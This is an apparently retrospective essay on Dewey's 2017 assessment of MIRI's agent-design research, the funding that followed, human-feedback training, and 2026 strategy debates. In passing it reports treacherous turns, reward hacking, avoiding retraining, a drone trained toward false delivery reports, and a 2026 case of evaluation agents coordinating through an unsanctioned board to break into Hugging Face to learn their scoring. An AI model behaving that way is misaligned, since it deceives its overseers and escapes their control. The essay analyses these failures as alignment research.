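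Dewey thought he was most likely to become more optimistic about HRAD through attempts to apply it to existing systems, and he suggested one in the comments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has to estimate who is winning from positions it can't search to the end. The rules of Go already fix the answer, as the definition of pi fixes its digits, so the program is in effect dealing with logical uncertainty. Perhaps HRAD could explain how such programs fail. Success would have been evidence that HRAD applies to systems like today's. But much of Dewey's credence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI won't resemble those systems, and he didn't know how to get much evidence about that.

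### The shortage of advocates

His second reservation was that HRAD had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He thought a reasonable number of researchers would recognise good basic science even if it wasn't to their taste, and would be more interested if the work applied to systems like their own.

Dewey believed that some of the lack of interest was social, because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, but he gave reasons for thinking this didn't explain most of it. The outside reviewers of 2016 had described MIRI's papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, and in several cases some of them had found the work novel and impressive. He had also talked at length with the technical advisors and was fairly sure that their doubts came from technical knowledge and research taste. The advisors'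 assessment was probably his most important single piece of evidence on this question.

He also had something close to a controlled comparison, because researchers at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre had published on other topics MIRI had proposed, including value specification and corrigibility (building a system that lets people correct it). The same unusual organisation had proposed both sets, so its reputation alone can't explain why researchers took up one and not the other. The comparison is imperfect because value specification is closer to what machine learning researchers already do, and they may have found it more familiar.

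One commenter, who had been in the field for four years, thought Dewey could learn very little from the AI community's response because people weren't aware of MIRI's work. This is a good objection to counting the silence of thousands of researchers as evidence. It doesn't affect the judgments of people who had read the papers, but there were only about a dozen of those.

Dewey himself raised what he considered the best argument against his inference, which was that he had judged MIRI's work on decision theory differently. That work had few advocates among professional philosophers, yet he was pretty sure it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. He blamed the general lack of interest on social dynamics and poor communication, and the same reasoning might apply to HRAD.

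He answered that he knew of no comparable group of informed outsiders who were convinced by HRAD as a whole. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend almost entirely on the advisors and very little on the lack of outside advocates. Decision theory is also part of HRAD, so Dewey thought that part of the programme was excellent philosophy but still doubted that it would help anyone build safe AI.

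### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey's third reservation was that another approach, which he called learning to reason from humans, looked more promising. Most AI systems learn to approximate some function, such as which action will earn the most reward, and any reasoning they do develops as a by-product. Dewey favoured training the reasoning directly, so that each step matches what people demonstrate or approve of. His view relied heavily on Paul Christiano's writing, though he had a broader family of methods in mind.

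Reasoning in human-approved steps is appealing because the sandwich drone would then break into the scoring software only if a chain of such steps led there, and people planning a delivery don't normally think that way. Dewey also wanted systems to notice when they were in unfamiliar territory or about to do something with serious consequences, and to check with people first.

Christiano argued that this doesn't require a perfect model of human judgement, because a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to work out that they don't want it to kill them. In his view, a wide range of interpretations of human preferences around the right one are good enough. A system that starts with any of them will ask what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, and this will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

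*Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, an earlier forum post, gives a reason to worry about values that are only "good enough". It describes a towel-folding robot that has learned human values well but has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance each second of deciding to take over the world. The robot has about a 73% chance of getting through a year of testing without making that decision, but on average it would make it after about three years. Christiano's crater helps only if the system reliably stays inside it, and Dewey listed reliability among the open problems.

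Dewey expected his preferred approach to fit current AI research and to cope better with unanticipated problems, since researchers wouldn't have to find and formalise every important problem beforehand. If the lack of HRAD-style understanding proved dangerous, he thought researchers would probably be able to notice some informative failures in weaker systems. He made an exception for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. A commenter also argued that even if AI improves slowly, a system that benefits from cooperating until it has a decisive advantage may give no warning.

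Wei Dai, who also raised the objection about the advisors' backgrounds, was the main critic of this part. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it might look better than MIRI's only because nobody had found its problems yet. It had received at least ten times less online discussion than MIRI's, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it. Different readers might each have thought of one objection and decided it wasn't so serious, without knowing how many other objections there were.

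Christiano agreed with the basic point, but replied that his proposal was much easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing pseudocode and code. He also thought many of its problems would eventually appear in MIRI's approach. Ideal induction, for instance, has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Another commenter, whom Dewey called Jacob, noted that Christiano had also spent far fewer words defending his approach. Dewey thought Dai's worry had some merit, but found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid and much easier to understand.

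Dai had an explanation for that as well. He said arguments look simple until someone asks the awkward questions, and he gave competition as an example. If a human overseer disapproves of a powerful but dangerous technique and a rival developer uses it anyway, the safe system must match the rival without it, and explaining how it could do so complicates the case for the approach. Christiano wanted his systems to be competitive but said the approach didn't strictly require it, and that a fair comparison should hold both approaches to the same goal. MIRI hoped to gain a lead through fundamental insights that would produce better AI. One commenter thought both hopes were very unlikely to come true.

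Dai's objection about competition is the more serious of the two. More discussion would fix a lack of scrutiny, whereas a large loss of performance could make a sound method useless in the kind of race that worried Dewey. But this objection favours HRAD only if HRAD would do better, and nobody in the exchange gave a good reason to expect that.

Another question was whether relying on human approval would limit a system to human-level performance. Christiano's answer was to proceed in stages. A person spends an hour on a task and trains an AI system to do it in milliseconds. That system can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor. At one millisecond per task, it can complete 3.6 million steps in that hour, each of which would take the person an hour. The worry is that errors also build up from stage to stage. If each stage had a 99% chance of preserving alignment (a made-up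 figure), 50 stages would preserve it only about 61% of the time.

### From 25% to 10%

Dewey attached a number to each part of the argument, with question marks after the first and third.

| Credence | Claim |
|---|---|
| 25% | HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems |
| About 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research |
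| 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising than HRAD |
| About 10% | Mature HRAD would significantly help, given the other research |

He said the last figure was the one relevant to decisions. He didn't show how he combined the others, so the arithmetic below is a reconstruction.

The first drop, from 25% to 20%, is small. If HRAD can help only where it applies, these figures imply an 80% chance that it helps once it applies. So almost all of the pessimism up to this point is about whether HRAD applies. The shortage of advocates either lowers the estimate by about five percentage points or is already part of the 25%.

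The second step is harder to follow. If the 75% is the chance that the rival approach works, and HRAD is useless if it does, then there is a 25% chance that HRAD is needed. Multiplying this by 20% gives 5%, half of Dewey's figure. To get 10%, HRAD has to remain useful in half of the cases where it would have helped on its own, which could happen in several ways.

The two approaches don't succeed or fail independently. If learning from humans fails 50% of the time in the 20% of worlds where HRAD would help, it would have to fail about 19% of the time in the other worlds to keep its overall failure rate at 25%, since 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.1875 = 0.25. A higher failure rate where HRAD would help is plausible because Dewey thought parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary for reliability, and in those worlds learning from humans would fail without them.

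HRAD might also help when the rival succeeds. If the two are independent, it would need to help in a third of those cases to reach 0.10: 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓) = 0.10. Dewey said a successful rival wouldn't leave much room for HRAD, so a third seems a bit high.

Alternatively, the 75% may not be a chance of success. It comes under a heading about which research looks more promising, and the more promising approach can still fail. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted Christiano as giving his own approach "something like 50-50" odds of possibly working. Replacing 75% with 50% makes the product exactly 10%. That's probably a coincidence, since Dewey was considering a wider set of methods than Christiano's, but it shows how much depends on what the 75% measures.

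Finally, Dewey gave weight to the opinion of MIRI's researchers. He wrote that their optimism significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to hold, and that it would be wrong to put only a 1% chance on their views being closer to the truth than his. If his own reasoning gave 5% and MIRI's gave 80%, for example, a weight of about 7% on MIRI's view would be enough to raise the average to 10%.

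The first and last of these explanations seem the most likely, and both could be true. In any case, the 10% is a judgement informed by the other numbers rather than calculated from them, so the difference between 10% and 5% doesn't mean much.

It is also unclear whether MIRI would have objected to the 25%. Dewey wasn't sure how much he and MIRI disagreed about applicability, and thought the real dispute might be about whether anything else could work. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, a later summary of the public debate, sets out several cases for HRAD because its author found it unclear what the two sides disagreed about.

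### Some funding, but no expansion

A 10% chance of significantly helping with a problem this large is a lot, and Dewey was excited to support at least some HRAD work. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect the work, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference if it turned out to matter. Dewey also trusted MIRI's researchers, and MIRI could use money immediately, whereas other technical safety grants had usually taken significant staff time as well as money.

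Field building counted against HRAD. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks, and HRAD did much less for this goal because it attracted few AI researchers. He still wanted enough of the work to continue that evidence could accumulate, other researchers could come across it, and people could find out if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

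One commenter suspected that Dewey would have called MIRI's size about right even if it had been half or twice as large. The commenter would want as many people as were available to work on a topic with a 10% chance of being instrumental in avoiding catastrophe.

The 10% doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because it applies only if HRAD reaches a high level of maturity. Dewey didn't estimate how likely that was. If the chance was 30%, and doubling MIRI's research staff would raise it to 35%, the expansion would add 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point, to the chance that HRAD significantly helps. That could still be well worth the money, but it is much less than 10%, and the figure depends on an estimate nobody had made.

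Another commenter asked why a foundation as rich as Good Ventures shouldn't fund every decent opportunity in so small a field. Dewey doesn't really answer this in his post. If staff time limited the other grants more than money did, a larger grant to MIRI needn't have displaced any of them. His argument explains why he preferred other work to HRAD, but it's a less convincing reason not to fund more of both.

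## What has happened since the assessment

### MIRI's later grants

In October 2017, three months after Dewey wrote that MIRI's size seemed about right, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, up from $500,000 the year before. It was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). The grant covered half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, on condition that other donors supplied the rest. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation would not depend too heavily on it.

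A very positive review of logical induction, a MIRI result that the outside reviewers of 2016 never saw, did much to change Open Philanthropy's mind, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

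The review is relevant to Dewey's reservation about the shortage of advocates. He had written in July that he didn't know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind, and that a lot would depend on who they were and what story they told. One excellent advocate for one result is real evidence, but it does little to resolve his main doubt, which was whether HRAD would apply to the systems people build. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, and said only that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of great value had become much more robust. A credence of 10% is already a nontrivial chance, so Dewey could have supported the grant without changing his estimate. He doesn't seem to have published a revised one.

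Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, including a top-up that November, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), and recommended a further $7,703,750 in 2020. A separate $150,000 helped MIRI support programmers who were considering a move into AI safety. With the 2017 grant, these come to about $14.3 million, more than 28 times the 2016 grant.

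This growth doesn't show that Open Philanthropy came to think much better of HRAD. In both 2019 and 2020 it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee on grants to the effective altruism community set the amounts by pooling its members' judgements. The three large grants were also for general support, so MIRI could spend them on things other than HRAD.

### Dewey's departure and later work

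The 2021 fellowship class, which Dewey investigated, received about $1 million that April, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). In May 2021, Open Philanthropy called him its former program officer, so he had left by then. He may have left earlier and finished his work on the fellowship as a last task.

Open Philanthropy then funded Dewey as a grantee. The first grant, $175,000 in May 2021, paid for reports that would summarise existing alignment research and look into possible projects, so that junior researchers could see how to contribute. A second grant of $175,000 in 2022 supported a website explaining how AI poses a global risk, along with proposals for safety experiments. In 2017 he had favoured both kinds of work, field building and experiments, over HRAD.

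Technical grantmaking remained short of staff after Dewey left. Ajeya Cotra, who began making grants in November 2022, later described herself as the only person at Open Philanthropy focused primarily on funding technical research projects. Dewey had said in 2017 that technical safety grants took significant staff time, and staff time apparently remained a constraint for years.

### Has HRAD been useful?

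Dewey gave HRAD a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI systems, and much of that came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of 2017. This has since become less likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that he saw a 40% chance of advanced AI being very different, with HRAD applying in 45% of those cases and 12% of the others. The total is 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.12, or about 25%. If the chance of very different AI falls to 10%, the total falls to about 15% without any new evidence about HRAD itself.

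Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, supports the premise of this calculation in his history of the field, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Christiano had argued that people might build AI with general human-level abilities (AGI) without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have proved him right. But Ngo also thinks Christiano overlooked that understanding intelligence could help people align a neural network they had built without that understanding. On this view, HRAD doesn't have to supply the design for AGI, so its failure to do so counts less against it.

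Whether that rescues HRAD depends on which case for it one has in mind. Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, distinguished four:

- Incidental utility, meaning that the research may be useful in ways that aren't its main purpose. This is easy to satisfy and hard to refute. The 2017 review of logical induction is at least weak evidence for it.
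- Deconfusion, or clearing up basic confusions so that people can think properly about the problem. Ngo reports that in 2015 Soares was guided by the question of what MIRI would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Success here may never show up as a particular fix in a particular system.
- Precise specification, where the theory states exactly what a safe system should be like. This has aged worst, because developers train their systems and don't build them from a specification of good reasoning.
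- Prediction, where the theory helps people foresee how a system will behave. Ngo's proposal needs something like this, and so did Dewey's suggestion of using HRAD to explain how AlphaGo might fail.

The last is the easiest to test by experiment, and it has produced no well-known success. That is a poor result after nine years, though a small group of researchers did most of the work and far more people were improving neural networks.

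From 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into new research directions that it mostly kept private, and in *2020 Updates and Strategy* it said this newer work had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and its team working on agent foundations (the usual name for HRAD and closely related theory) left to work independently. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

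This is weaker evidence against HRAD than it may seem. MIRI's leaders had come to expect dangerous AI before anyone could solve alignment, and even a correct theory can arrive too late. Nor can anyone properly check Dewey's 10% estimate, because it was the chance that HRAD would significantly help if it reached a high level of maturity, which it hasn't. But a funder in 2017 also had to ask how likely HRAD was to mature in time, and the pessimists have looked right about that so far.

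### What became of learning from humans

Training on human feedback went from a research result to standard practice in about five years. In the usual method, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the outputs they prefer. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

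Developers then train the main system to produce outputs that score highly. Ngo recounts that this work began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments and then moved to language models. The training made such a difference to OpenAI's InstructGPT that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. ChatGPT, launched in 2022, used similar techniques.

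Dewey was right that learning from people would suit mainstream AI research, but his proposal was more demanding than rating finished answers. Suppose the sandwich drone delivers late, and an honest report scores 1 while a false report of a punctual delivery scores 3. The formula then predicts that the customer will prefer the false report about 88% of the time, so training pushes the drone towards lying. Under Dewey's proposal, people would also judge the reasoning, and they would presumably reject the step where the drone decides to lie. This helps only if the reasoning they see actually determines the drone's behaviour. Dewey contrasted his proposal with methods in which reasoning is only a by-product, and ordinary feedback training is closer to those.

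By 2018 researchers had several ideas for closing this gap. Christiano's was the staged process described earlier, which he called iterated amplification. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate the next ones. Ngo argues that the engineering work diverged from these proposals almost immediately, and that it differed little from what someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done. He also broadly agrees with Yudkowsky's criticism that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the many systems it combines. So the success of feedback training is only a weak test of Dewey's 75%, which concerned a broader and more ambitious family of methods.

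One part of the case Dewey borrowed from Christiano has held up well. Christiano had repeatedly written that AI systems would be good at predicting which behaviour people would rate highly long before they became catastrophically dangerous. By 2017 he expected human feedback to work pretty well with language models. Today's chatbots can predict that people would object to being killed. But a system that can predict what people want may not reliably act on it, and Christiano never thought the main danger was that AI systems would misunderstand human wishes.

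Some researchers now think AI alignment is much easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

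The same article argues that some of the biggest problems are still far from solved and that many more are coming. In 2017 Dewey said that finding serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD, but also more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general.

### Did the failures come early?

Dewey expected that if a lack of theory left designers exposed to unforeseen problems, some informative failures would probably appear in weaker systems first. Informative failures have appeared. Berger and Oehlsen list reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, and strategic behaviour to avoid retraining. Researchers have seen both even in fairly simple training environments.

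In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Before the investigation, one of the investigators had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that the evaluation had deliberately put several agents together.

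This fits the first half of Dewey's expectation, because the failure surprised experts and happened while people could still stop the systems and study them. The second half was that researchers could connect such failures to a need for HRAD-style understanding, if a lack of it was the cause. No published account of the break-in seems to make that connection. METR's explanation is that the agents gave too much weight to their scores, and the message board suggests poor isolation. HRAD's work on decision theory covers copies of an agent that coordinate without communicating, but these agents could send messages.

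Soares could also claim some support from the incident. He had warned in 2017 that developers might easily see that a system was misaligned and still be unable to fix it. Both men therefore expected early failures, and they disagree about what happens next. Dewey's view gains support if developers can fix the causes with better training and oversight. If the same kinds of failure keep returning in more capable systems, the case for a deeper theory gets stronger, though that theory needn't be MIRI's.

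Visible failures also can't rule out the treacherous turns for which Dewey made an exception, since those would give no warning.

### The 2026 dispute over strategy

In August 2026 Ngo published the first of his retrospectives on AI alignment and reopened the argument about Open Philanthropy's choices. He thought the field had planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and had mostly done the opposite. In an earlier post, he had called it a significant mistake for Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, to push so hard for engagement with the machine learning way of thinking. He saw more promise in agent foundations because he believes science advances through new concepts, and he thought most alignment research was no longer aimed at finding them.

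His second post supports the charge with an example. In 2021 John Schulman's group at OpenAI was building WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several safety-minded researchers joined. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and he considers ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. After the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy had worried that researchers would relabel ordinary work as safety. If Ngo is right, this later happened at the leading companies on a much larger scale.

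This is a serious problem for Dewey's preference for work that fits current AI research, because such work is also more likely to improve products. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if its developers had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo disagrees, partly because an early Bing chatbot trained without human feedback gave fairly unhinged answers. Ngo also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power.

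Wei Dai, who had questioned Open Philanthropy's choice of advisors in 2017, thought Ngo was too lenient towards MIRI. MIRI had planned to have a small team build a self-improving "Friendly AI", and Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at this. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited a statement from around 2013 that he couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting, and a former employee's later account of MIRI recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI, meant to carry out one decisive task.

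That evidence is indirect, but Ngo seems to have found it fairly persuasive. In his second post he writes that, as he understands it, MIRI was itself trying to build AGI based on agent foundations. His better reply was that MIRI's plan failed safely, because its first step was to solve the theory, and when that didn't happen, MIRI hadn't built anything dangerous. The $30 million for OpenAI carried a different kind of risk, because OpenAI could make its systems more capable whether or not anyone solved alignment. This is a good argument that more money for MIRI would have done little harm, but not that it would have done much good.

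Another commenter offered a simpler explanation for the field's record, which was that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment and that drawing attention to the importance of AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that Open Philanthropy had a much better option.

The most damaging comment for HRAD came from someone who had helped create the theory and had found the main result behind a paper on Löbian cooperation. The result concerns two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so it would be true that both cooperate. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem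 it can prove that both cooperate. Given enough time, both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The contributor loved this kind of work but didn't think it had much connection to aligning the AI people are now developing, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The difficulty is that a large neural network is made up of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do.

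A different critic doubted that there is a simple theory of intelligence to find, and expected every attempt at one to rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He is right that it's hard for people studying a subject to tell whether it is messy or just poorly understood. But he acknowledged that some fields have stayed messy, and his analogy doesn't help anyone predict whether the study of intelligence will be one of them.
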